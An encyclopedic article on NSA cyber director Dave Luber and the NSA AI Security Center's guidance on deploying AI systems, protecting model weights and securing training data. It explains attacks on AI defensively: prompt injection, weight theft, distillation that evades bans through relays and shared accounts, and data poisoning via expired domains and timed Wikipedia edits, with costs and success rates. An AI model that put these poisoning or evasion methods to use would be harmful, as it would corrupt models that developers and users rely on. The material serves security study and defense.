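# Dave Luber on securing AI systems at the NSA AI Security Center

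## Luber's career and the AI Security Center he took over

Dave Luber is an American cybersecurity official who ran the Cybersecurity Directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA) from 1 April 2024 to 30 May 2025. The NSA, part of the US Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, and its Cybersecurity Directorate defends the government's most sensitive computer systems. Since September 2023 the directorate has included the AI Security Center, a unit for the security of artificial intelligence. The center issued its first guidance two weeks into Luber's time as director.

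Luber's remarks on AI matter mainly because of the post he held. He was responsible for the security of systems that carry classified and military work, and he had earlier held senior jobs in the NSA's own hacking unit, so he knew intrusion as both attacker and defender. He is not an AI researcher, and he has spoken about AI in public only rarely and briefly. Much of what people might take for his views on AI comes from the agency's publications or from his colleagues.

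### Thirty-eight years at one agency

Luber came to the NSA through a high-school work-study program, former NSA deputy director George Barnes recalled in The Record's *NSA cyber director Luber to retire at month's end*. He started in 1987, at first automating the agency's business processes, according to a C4ISRNET conference biography. He studied at night, earning a bachelor's degree in computer and information science in 2001 and a master's in network security in 2004. He was chief of the Remote Operations Center and of Advanced Network Operations in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, according to *David Luber*, a profile from World Wide Technology, one of his current employers. He also directed NSA Colorado. He then became executive director of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He was its top civilian and third in command, over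 more than 12,000 people.

Luber moved to the Cybersecurity Directorate as deputy director in 2020. The NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024) gives 1 April 2024 as his first day as director. He succeeded Rob Joyce and was the third person to hold the post.

He retired fourteen months later, in spring 2025. The NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, was fired that April, while the Trump administration was cutting the agency's civilian staff. Luber had been due to give the annual "State of the Hack" address later that month at the RSA Conference, a large security gathering in San Francisco. Days after Haugh's firing he was off the program, and other federal officials cancelled too. Luber's deputy and the directorate's chief operating officer were also leaving, but The Record found that he retired in the ordinary way and did not take the early-exit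 offer. Nextgov's *NSA cyber chief to retire at end of month, people familiar say* cites a source as saying that he had been thinking about retiring for some time.

Luber has since founded a firm, Luber Cyber. The McCrary Institute (2026), a security policy center at Auburn University, lists him as a senior fellow under the firm's name. He is also chief advisor at World Wide Technology and sits on the advisory board of the defense contractor Core4ce. He therefore had commercial ties to the security business when he made his 2026 remarks.

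### What the directorate defends

The two groups that matter most for the AI guidance are National Security Systems, the government computer systems that carry classified, military or intelligence work, and the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that design and build what the military uses. In its *Cybersecurity Year in Review* for 2024, the NSA (2024) puts the number of these companies at more than 100,000.

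The directorate's authority over National Security Systems differs from its authority over defense companies. The NSA's director is the "National Manager" for National Security Systems, and Luber was the deputy National Manager, a role with some power to give orders. In fiscal year 2024, the National Manager's office issued eight emergency directives requiring immediate action and three binding operational directives. The AI documents are cybersecurity information sheets, which recommend practices but bind nobody. The April 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems (NSA, 2024) advised both the owners of National Security Systems and defense companies.

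### Nakasone's announcement and the study behind it

General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. An earlier internal NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to the Associated Press story *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (Fortune, 2023).

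Theft here mainly means copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to build it. Sabotage means tampering with a model so it fails or misleads the people who rely on it. A foreign government might steal a company's model to catch up with American AI, or sabotage a model to weaken a weapon or intelligence system that depends on it.

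Accounts differ on how urgent the threat was in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the study found adversaries already moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI. Nakasone's wording in Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) was more careful. He said adversaries were moving quickly to build and apply their own AI, and that the agency expected them to "begin to explore and exploit" such weaknesses. He also said American system owners and defense companies were already buying and building AI at a growing rate.

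Nakasone also said the job fell to the NSA because it had "particular responsibilities": it manages the security of National Security Systems and already knew the defense industry (Matishak, *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*). He placed the center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's unclassified site for working with companies, because he said AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The change was partly a reorganization, since the new center would consolidate AI security work the agency was already doing, according to the Defense Department's own news report (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). Nakasone did not say who would lead the center, how large it would grow or when it would be fully running.

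Luber was deputy director of the directorate at the time. No public comment by him on the study is known. By the time he took over, the center was two levels below him. Its chief, Tahira Mammen, ran a branch of the Collaboration Center, which belonged to his directorate.

### Three objectives and a definition

Luber's fullest statement about the center is in *Cybersecurity is National Security*, the second episode of the NSA's *No Such Podcast*, released in September 2024. He probably recorded it that spring, soon after his promotion, because he mentions setting up the center "six months ago" and points listeners to the guidance of 15 April. His fellow guest, Major General Jerry Carter, asked whether he had any thoughts about artificial intelligence, and Luber answered in fewer than 200 words.

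Luber said the center had three objectives. The first was to detect and counter foreign threats to AI systems the government would want to use in its National Security Systems. The second was to build "deep partnerships" with industry and with people in the military and intelligence services who want to use AI. The third was to develop and promote best practices for securing AI. He gave the April guidance as an example and promised more.

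These objectives are the agency's position more than Luber's personal opinion. The NSA printed the same three, nearly word for word, in its 2024 review, which describes the partners as "AI vendors and users" and expands "best practices" to include evaluation methods and risk frameworks, a list Nakasone had already used in 2023. The topics Luber raised when he had a freer choice are probably a better guide to his priorities. Later in the same episode, a host asked where he saw the agency in five or ten years. Luber named workforce training, encryption that a quantum computer could not break, and Zero Trust, which means designing a network on the assumption that an intruder will get in, so that each access is checked and movement inside is limited. He did not mention AI in that answer or in the letter he signed at the front of the 2024 review, although the review has a chapter on it.

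His list also differs in emphasis from the study that led to the center. Luber's objective on foreign threats concerns AI that the government itself would use. That covers sabotage well enough. The theft of a model from the company that built it is a different problem, since the company may have no defense contract and its model may never run on a government network. Nakasone had said outright that foreign actors must not steal American AI capabilities. The NSA kept the point in its 2024 review, where the center works with partners to understand threats to intellectual property, but Luber left it out of his podcast answer. (The review's sentence on the subject has lost its verb: the center will be integral to "preventing malicious foreign actors from our country's innovative AI capabilities".)

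The center has been renamed since Luber's tenure, and its web page is now titled the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The page lists three "tenets" in the same order as Luber's objectives, but their scope is wider. Luber spoke of foreign threats to systems the government would want to use, while the page covers vulnerabilities that affect the nation and its allies. These can include vulnerabilities that no foreign service has found, or that are in products the government never buys. The agency has also gone from Nakasone's forecast to stating on the page that it knows adversaries "are using and testing tools" against AI systems.

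AI security means protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", a definition that has hardly changed since Nakasone first gave it. The agency does not match the three verbs to particular attacks, but each has a natural reading. A system learns the wrong thing through data poisoning, when somebody plants false or harmful examples in its training data. It does the wrong thing when an attacker feeds it inputs that steer it off its task. It reveals the wrong thing when a user gets it to disclose secrets it picked up in training.

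The agency's next sentence narrows the phrase to practices that protect training data, models, abilities and lifecycles from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". The concern is therefore mostly with attackers, though the phrase on its own could also cover a model that behaves badly without one. Alignment, which to AI researchers usually means whether a model is honest or does what its makers intended, appears to fall outside the definition unless someone has tampered with the model.

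On the page, the agency also presents AI security as only modestly different from ordinary cybersecurity. It treats the work as an extension of secure software development to new objects, including the training data, the training frameworks and the model itself. On that view, it made sense to put the work in a directorate full of network defenders.

### From intercepted signals to a hunt guide

Luber talked about partnership more than the other two objectives, though seldom in connection with AI. He described the method in the podcast and again in Cyber Focus' *Signals Intelligence, Zero Trust, and the Next Generation Workforce* (2024), an interview with Frank Cilluffo of the McCrary Institute.

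It begins with signals intelligence, as the NSA listens in on foreign hackers and learns how they work. Most of this is secret, often because it would reveal the source. So the agency separates, in Luber's phrase, "what we know from how we know it". For example, it helps any defender to know that a group favors a certain command, and the NSA can share that without disclosing the intercept it came from. NSA analysts then take the finding to the Collaboration Center and compare it with what company analysts see on their own networks. Luber insisted that the value lay in this contact between analysts. Because the agency sees the attacker's side and the company sees the victim's, each can tell the other where to look next. Finally, the NSA publishes the findings, usually with other US agencies and allied governments. Luber told Cilluffo that keeping the insights within the defense industry would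 have been "a major shortfall" for the rest of government.

His standard example was a guide to finding Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. Seven agencies from five countries, including CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published the advisory in May 2023 as *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*. "Living off the land" means breaking in and then using only the tools already on the machine. Luber told Cilluffo that Volt Typhoon was so hard to catch because it was holding access for later use and might return only every 90 days to check that the access still worked. A spy who steals designs has to move a lot of data out, and defenders can notice the spike.

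The exchange gave defenders specific signs to look for, as one example in the advisory shows. Intruders run ntdsutil, a standard Windows administration tool, to copy the database that holds the scrambled passwords of everyone on a network, which they can then try to crack elsewhere. Because they have installed nothing, security software that watches for foreign programs doesn't detect them. But the copying leaves entries in a Windows log, and the agencies list four event numbers to filter for and a file name to look for in the results. They also warn that administrators run many of the same commands for legitimate reasons, so a match is grounds only for investigation.

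According to the advisory, private companies identified the activity as affecting networks across American critical infrastructure. Luber liked to point people to the acknowledgments, which he said included "over a dozen" companies on the podcast and "about a dozen" with Cilluffo. They list eleven by name, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco Talos, Google's Threat Analysis Group, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, plus unnamed "additional industry partners."

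This is good evidence that the method works against a skilled state hacker, but weaker evidence that it works against AI threats. The advisory predates the AI Security Center by four months and concerns Windows networks. Luber has given no public example of an AI threat that went through the same steps, from an intercept to a shared finding to published advice. In the Cilluffo interview, AI comes up only in passing, in an answer about student competitions.

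### How far the partnerships reached AI companies

In its 2024 review, the NSA reports that the Collaboration Center grew from one industry partner to more than 1,300 in four years, with over 800 channels for exchange and around 35,000 exchanges between analysts in the past year. It labels the 1,300 as Defense Industrial Base partners and gives no separate count of AI companies. The chapter on AI names no AI companies, only kinds of partner such as US industry, national laboratories and universities. Mammen is quoted there on sharing threats and research "across the AI industry", also without naming a company.

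The best evidence that AI developers were involved at all comes from Kristina Walter, who became chief of the Collaboration Center in June 2024. She told The Washington Times (2024) that September about a few partnerships with "big frontier companies", in which the NSA would share what it knew about states that attack or misuse AI so that the companies could disrupt the activity themselves. She wanted "quality over quantity" and expected to publish joint advisories with the firms, which she would not name. The newspaper noted that Nakasone had by then joined the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Walter said her team had not dealt with him in that capacity.

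The public record of Luber's tenure shows mainly defense contractors, plus general technology and security firms. Google and Microsoft build leading AI models, and both appear in the Volt Typhoon acknowledgments, but for their threat-hunting teams' work on network intrusions. Based on Walter's account, the NSA was likely talking to at least some AI laboratories by the autumn of 2024, though outsiders can't check how many there were or what the laboratories got from it.

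Secrecy of this kind is normal for an intelligence agency, and a company might have its own reasons to keep quiet about working with one. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was more open. In August 2024 it announced research agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by name. Its successor did the same in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

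## April 2024: the guidance on deploying AI systems and protecting model weights

The NSA's AI Security Center issued its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on 15 April 2024. The center wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

In his two sentences in the press release, Luber said that AI "brings unprecedented opportunity" but can also open the way to malicious activity, and that the NSA was "uniquely positioned" to advise on it. He did not single out any measure. He had been director for only two weeks, so most of the drafting was probably done while he was still deputy, and nobody has said publicly how much of the guidance he shaped. It is best read as the position of seven agencies.

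The guidance is meant for organizations that run an AI system somebody else built, on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover companies that use a chatbot on the vendor's servers, or the design and development of models, for which the agencies refer to guidelines from 2023. The laboratories that train the most valuable models are therefore not the main audience, even though the agencies single out model weights for special protection.

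### A contractor installs a model

The guidance best fits cases such as a maker of military aircraft parts that buys a language model to help its engineers search maintenance records and plans to run it on its own servers.

Much of the work comes before the company receives the model. The NSA and its partners want the person responsible for the company's cybersecurity to be responsible for the AI system's too, so that the data scientists and the IT department don't each leave it to the other. The company should put security requirements in the purchase contract and make the developer supply a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how. It should also look at where the training data came from, if the supplier will disclose it. These checks guard against a careless or compromised supplier, though they rely a good deal on that supplier's candor.

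When the file arrives, the company checks its hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents. If somebody altered the file on the way, its hash will differ from the one the developer published. An attacker who can replace a file on a download site may also be able to replace the published hash. The developer's digital signature is a stronger check because only someone with the developer's private key can produce it. Neither check detects problems that were already in the model when the developer signed it.

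The file format also affects security. The agencies mention safetensors, a format for storing weights, only as an example of something to encrypt, and they don't explain why a buyer should prefer it. Many models have circulated as Python "pickle" files, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so a malicious file can run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model. A safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so the company should ask for that format. The numbers could still hide a backdoor, a behavior that a secret phrase triggers.

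For this reason the agencies advise companies to inspect a new model in a separate development zone before running it on the main network. The inspection should use scanners for malicious code "if and when available", a phrase that reflects how immature such tools were in 2024. The company should then run the model inside a hardened container or virtual machine, behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. If the model or the software around it is malicious, the isolation should keep it from reaching the aircraft designs on the next server or sending them out. The agencies also want the company to be able to block a suspect user immediately, or cut all incoming connections in a major incident.

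Most of this is ordinary network security, and the agencies present it that way, writing that "Models are software". They tag many of the measures with references to a general list of minimum practices that CISA and NIST recommend to every organization. The advice on scanning models for malicious code, testing them with hostile inputs and filtering user input has no such tag, so the tags are a rough guide to which measures are specific to AI.

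### Running it day to day

Engineers and programs reach the model through an application programming interface (API). The NSA and its partners recommend the usual protections for it, such as authentication to keep out unauthorized users and encrypted connections to prevent eavesdropping. They also recommend checking and cleaning all input to reduce the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text that should only be data as an instruction. For example, someone could add a line to a maintenance record telling the model to include other customers' records in its answer.

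This measure is probably the least suited to its threat. A filter can spot a hostile database command because such commands have a fixed grammar, but a hostile instruction in English looks much like any other English sentence. Limiting which files the model can open would protect the contractor more, because the model can leak only the files it can read.

The agencies also ask for logs of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and for alerts when somebody changes the model's settings or tries to extract data from it. The company should archive each release with its hash so it can restore the last good version if an update goes wrong.

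| Measure | What it guards against | Ordinary or specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access by role, with multifactor login and dedicated workstations for administrators | Stolen passwords; users who reach the model's settings | Ordinary |
| Audits and penetration tests by outside experts | Holes that the company's own staff overlooked | Ordinary, applied to a new object |
| Alerts on very frequent or repetitive inputs | Automated probing of the model through its answers | Specific to AI |
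| Monitoring for data drift, a change over time in the data the model receives | Tampering, or a plain loss of accuracy | Specific to AI |
| Software patches | Known flaws in servers and graphics chips | Ordinary |
| Full evaluation of each new model version | Updates that bring in errors or weaken security | Mostly specific to AI |
| Backups and logs that nobody can alter | Ransomware; intruders who erase their traces | Ordinary |
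| Permanent deletion of leftover models and keys | Recovery of secrets from discarded copies | Ordinary, extended to models |

Some of these alarms will go off without an attack. If the contractor starts servicing a new type of aircraft, its maintenance records will change and the monitoring will report drift. Such a report is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack, as with the Windows log entries in the Volt Typhoon guide.

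### Why a copied model is a lasting loss

The NSA and its partners call model weights "the essence of the AI system" because the weights condense all the computing power, collected data and improvements in method that went into training. Someone who steals the file containing the weights gets the benefit of all of these. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process.

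After an ordinary break-in, a company can change its passwords and rebuild its machines, but it cannot recall stolen weights. The thief can run the copy in private and train away its restrictions, and the developer cannot monitor its use or switch it off. According to RAND, this had already happened to one leading model by 2024, and arguably to a second. The agencies do not mention that the copy loses value as better models appear.

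How much the contractor needs to protect the model's weights depends on which model it bought. If the developer has released the weights to the public, guarding one more copy achieves nothing, as RAND points out. If the contractor then trains the model further on its own maintenance records, the new weights do need guarding, because they may retain some of the records' contents. The April guidance doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

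The NSA and its partners recommend hardening the interfaces first, so that an API returns only the data a task needs. The contractor's engineers, for instance, need only the model's answer, not the probability it gave to every possible next word. The agencies say this hinders model inversion, which usually means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs. It should also hinder model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from many answers.

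The agencies also recommend that the company disable any communication functions the storage machines don't need, and protect those machines against "side channels", such as electromagnetic emissions that reveal what a chip is doing. They want storage "aggressively" isolated in a vault, a separate network enclave or a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device for encryption keys. Access should require two people acting together, so that nobody can get the weights by bribing a single administrator.

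The hardware security module makes more sense for the keys than for the weights. RAND put the size of leading models' weights in the terabytes, and said industry had yet to develop a comparable device that could hold them while still letting people use the model. Encrypting stored weights also doesn't protect them while the model runs, because they normally have to be decrypted in memory. The agencies did not mention confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. RAND's experts strongly favored it but judged that it was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

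Luber has made no known public remark about states stealing model weights. The nearest statement from the NSA's leadership during his tenure came from General Haugh, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington in September 2024. The Defense Department's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* quotes him as saying that the agency thought about AI security through "the protection of intellectual property" and through defending models so that people use them properly. The quoted remarks don't mention weights or any particular country, so the detailed position on weights is the one in the April document.

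### Measured against RAND's security levels

RAND's narrower study, published that same spring, examined what it would take to stop a given attacker from stealing a leading model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. They then described five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional opportunists. Level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and malicious insiders, and level 4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. Level 5 is meant to stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

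The April guidance contains parts of nearly all of these. Multifactor login belongs to RAND's level 1, outside security reviews to level 2, two-person authorization to level 3, and isolated weight storage and protection against emissions to level 4. But the guidance doesn't specify which measures the contractor needs together to stop which attacker. The contractor could build storage fit for level 4 and leave a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded backup server. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

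The gaps are widest for attacks that aren't digital. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and breaking into the building. The agencies recommend two-person control and software that flags unusual behavior by staff, but they don't cover guards, locks or vetting. The contractor will already have some of these because of its military work. RAND's level 3 includes NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements that defense contractors handling sensitive unclassified information generally have to meet. Even a contractor that fully complies has met only one requirement of a level designed to stop criminals and insiders. Defending against the foreign states that Nakasone talked about when he announced the center requires at least level 4, which calls for four independent layers of defense.

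RAND's scale is a matter of judgment. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

RAND judged level 5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. The first version of a standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's method to the know-how behind the models. They report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance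 about every eight months. Securing the weights does not stop a rival from learning such a technique, perhaps from only a conversation or a glance at a screen, and saving a great deal of money by using it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Storing model weights securely doesn't prevent distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires only the ability to ask the stronger model questions. RAND included it in a 2024 list of 38 attack routes. The April guidance doesn't use the term "distillation", but its advice to watch for very frequent inputs and for attempts to collect a model's answers in bulk would catch crude attempts.

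The NSA took up the subject on 8 September 2026, more than a year after Luber retired, when it published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) with CISA and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies got around regional bans through gray-market relays called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. The agencies concede that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion, and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

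Some of the claims about specific models look shaky and call for caution. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI gives that model's weights away. These slips don't refute the main charge, and Google had separately reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

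China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance but, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, did not answer any of the allegations about particular companies. The commerce ministry has a better case when it calls distillation common. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that AI companies commonly distill other systems in legitimate work, and that American developers face lawsuits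 over their own training data. But that doesn't refute the charge that these six companies used relays and shared accounts to get past restrictions.

Distillation does less damage per attack than theft. The copier gets only an approximation, has to pay for its own training, and loses access to the original model when the provider cuts it off. In a White House memo that April, science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that foreign developers should have little confidence in models built this way, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His argument was partly a prediction that defenses would improve, and it is hard to reconcile with the agencies' later finding that distillation had significantly shortened Chinese development times.

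Besides better detection and information sharing between companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese distillation traffic*, reports that providers would do this without telling the user. A provider that mistakes a heavy but honest customer for a distiller would then secretly give that customer worse answers. The aircraft-parts company avoids that risk by running the model on its own servers, and it has little to fear from distillers because only its own engineers use the model.

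### Whether voluntary advice changes anything

The April guidance is voluntary and says that not all of it will apply everywhere. Critics of the wider American approach think this is far too little. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argued that light-touch policy was leaving the country's most advanced AI research open to theft and sabotage by Chinese intelligence. According to RAND, an organization can also follow a flexible framework and still be insecure, because each organization decides for itself what "enough" means. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies have since put more weight on results. Their June 2026 joint statement on AI and cyber risk told company leaders that having controls was not enough, and that they must be confident the controls would work in a real incident (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

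The objection is strong for the laboratories, which face the most capable attackers and for which the April guidance was not mainly written. It is weaker for the aircraft-parts company, since most of the guidance covers security fundamentals, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed are important. Stricter rules might also lead companies to focus on a checklist and neglect their own weak points.

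The document also reached organizations well outside defense. A day after its release, Health-ISAC's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advised members of the health-sector security network who used AI in their operations to become familiar with it. The Illinois body that regulates lawyers has a copy of *Deploying AI Systems Securely* on its website. These examples show that organizations shared the guidance, but not whether anyone followed it.

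A shared list can still help a buyer in negotiations. A large AI developer can easily refuse a small contractor that asks for a threat model. The developer has more reason to prepare one if seven agencies in five countries have told every such buyer to require it, and it can then give the same document to all of them.

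## May 2025 and after: the data security guidance and the center since Luber left

The April 2024 guidance dealt mostly with the model and the machines it runs on. On 22 May 2025, eight days before Luber retired, the AI Security Center published guidance on the data with NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025). The Australian, British and New Zealand agencies also signed it, but Canada's, which had signed the 2024 guidance, did not. *AI Data Security* starts from the premise that a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the logic.

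The agencies wrote the guidance for organizations that use AI in their daily work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defense companies, owners of National Security Systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. This is a wider group than the year before.

The guidance never mentions Luber, and the NSA (2025) quotes no official in its press release, whereas he had supplied two sentences for the 2024 release. He has made no known public remark about data poisoning or data drift. The center presumably drafted the guidance while he ran the directorate, but no public evidence connects him with it more closely.

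### Three ways data can mislead a model

The data supply chain is a risk because few organizations gather all their own data. The aircraft-parts company might train its model further on records from an outside repair firm, and the model it bought probably learned from web pages that nobody at the company has read. Mistakes and planted falsehoods in either source end up in the company's model and in any model that somebody builds on it.

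Maliciously modified data mainly means data poisoning. For example, a hostile insider could add false repair histories to the maintenance records so that the model learns to classify a failing part as sound. The agencies also include problems that can occur without an attacker, such as missing descriptions of what a dataset contains, unrepresentative samples, and accidental duplicates, which give too much weight to the repeated data.

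Data drift occurs when the data a deployed model receives becomes different from the data it was trained on. The agencies' examples include a supplier that switches from miles to kilometers, a new type of malware that was not in an antivirus model's training data, and a merger that changes which employees open which files, so that a security model wrongly flags them as intruders.

NSA, CISA, FBI and partners say that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be poisoning, but this rule is weak. A switch from miles to kilometers is abrupt but innocent. An attacker can also poison data a little at a time, and Volt Typhoon has shown that state hackers can be patient. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase may produce no visible change until somebody uses the phrase.

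### What the safeguards can prove

The agencies recommend ten practices, and five of them do most of the work against tampering.

A provenance record is a log of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies want it kept in a signed ledger where people can add entries but not remove them. The log doesn't keep bad data out, but if the repair firm later discovers that an intruder had been editing its files, the aircraft-parts company can find every record from the firm, remove them and retrain. Without the log, it might have to throw everything away.

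Hashes and digital signatures protect a dataset the same way they protect a model file, by exposing any change made in storage or in transit. Datasets change more often than finished models, so the agencies want the company to sign the original data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. An employee with a key can still sign a false record, but the signature identifies that employee.

The agencies specify methods for making signatures that a quantum computer could not forge. Luber had named quantum-resistant encryption among his priorities for the agency, and the subject has become more pressing since he left. In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the White House's cyber office and the two agencies link new cryptographic capabilities to progress in AI.

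Access control limits how many people and accounts can change the data, which reduces the risk of poisoning, and how many can read it, which reduces the risk of leaks. The agencies add that a model's output should normally carry the same classification as its input. If the model can read restricted drawings, the company should treat its answers as restricted too.

Encryption protects training data less than its prominence in the guidance suggests. It stops a thief from reading stolen data, and an encrypted connection makes tampering in transit detectable. But a record that was poisoned before encryption is still poisoned when the company decrypts it for training.

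None of these five measures detects drift, because drifting data still comes from the right source with the right hash and a valid signature. The agencies recommend handling drift by comparing incoming data statistically with the training data, watching the model's outputs, and retraining regularly on current data. Each retraining gives a poisoner another chance to corrupt the model, so the agencies also want the company to check new data and user feedback as strictly as the original training data.

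The other five practices are secure computing environments, certified storage devices, secure deletion, regular risk assessments, and privacy techniques such as masking personal details. These are mostly ordinary data protection measures.

### Forty thousand images for $60

The agencies took much of their account of poisoned web data from an experiment in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues. One dataset in the experiment, LAION-400M, is a list of 408 million web addresses of images, with captions but without the images themselves. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images from the original websites, possibly years after the curator did.

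Some of those websites' domain names have since expired. Anyone can buy an expired name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the person training a model doesn't get the picture the curator saw.

They priced the expired domains, starting with those that offered the most images per dollar, and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the dataset, or 40,800 of its 408 million images.

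To see whether such a small share could do harm, the researchers swapped 1,000 images in their own copy, or one in 408,000, and trained an image-recognition model on it. They got the model to mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers had to pick images whose captions already suited their purpose, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The $60 price therefore doesn't cover the 1,000-image attack, although an amateur could afford either.

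The researchers also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and counted visitors. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served an error message instead. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The one domain that fit the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### What a recorded hash catches

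In the remedy the agencies adopted, the curator publishes a hash of every image and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match its hash. This catches every swap made after the curator recorded the hash. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, but three newer datasets came out without them.

One reason for reluctance may be the amount of data lost. The researchers had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, many probably just because their owners had resized them or saved them in another format. A downloader that required exact matches would discard all 1.8 million, 62% of the images still online, to guard against a few malicious ones. Looser hashes ignore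 small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

A hash also can't detect data that was already bad when the curator computed the hash, so the timing matters. COYO-700M, another image dataset, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for under $1,000 in total. If its curators had downloaded the images again that day to compute hashes, any images that a buyer of those domains had substituted would later have passed the hash check.

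Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Model developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia takes twice a month on a published schedule, copying articles in order. The researchers could predict to within about half an hour when Wikipedia would copy a given article. An attacker can insert a falsehood just before then. Even if editors remove it minutes later, it stays in the snapshot, and the snapshot's hash will still match. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and thought that account bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. The agencies repeat the 6.5% without this caveat. They suggest copying the articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until editors have reviewed it.

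Raw crawls of the web are even harder to verify because there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. They advise organizations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it for now.

The aircraft-parts company can do little of this itself, because the developer of its model chose the training data. The agencies therefore want buyers to ask developers to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. A developer could honestly certify this even if it had failed to notice that the data was poisoned.

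### How few documents are enough

The agencies also suggested adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. They said this works only if there are few poisoned examples. Five months later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute cast doubt on whether it works even with few poisoned examples.

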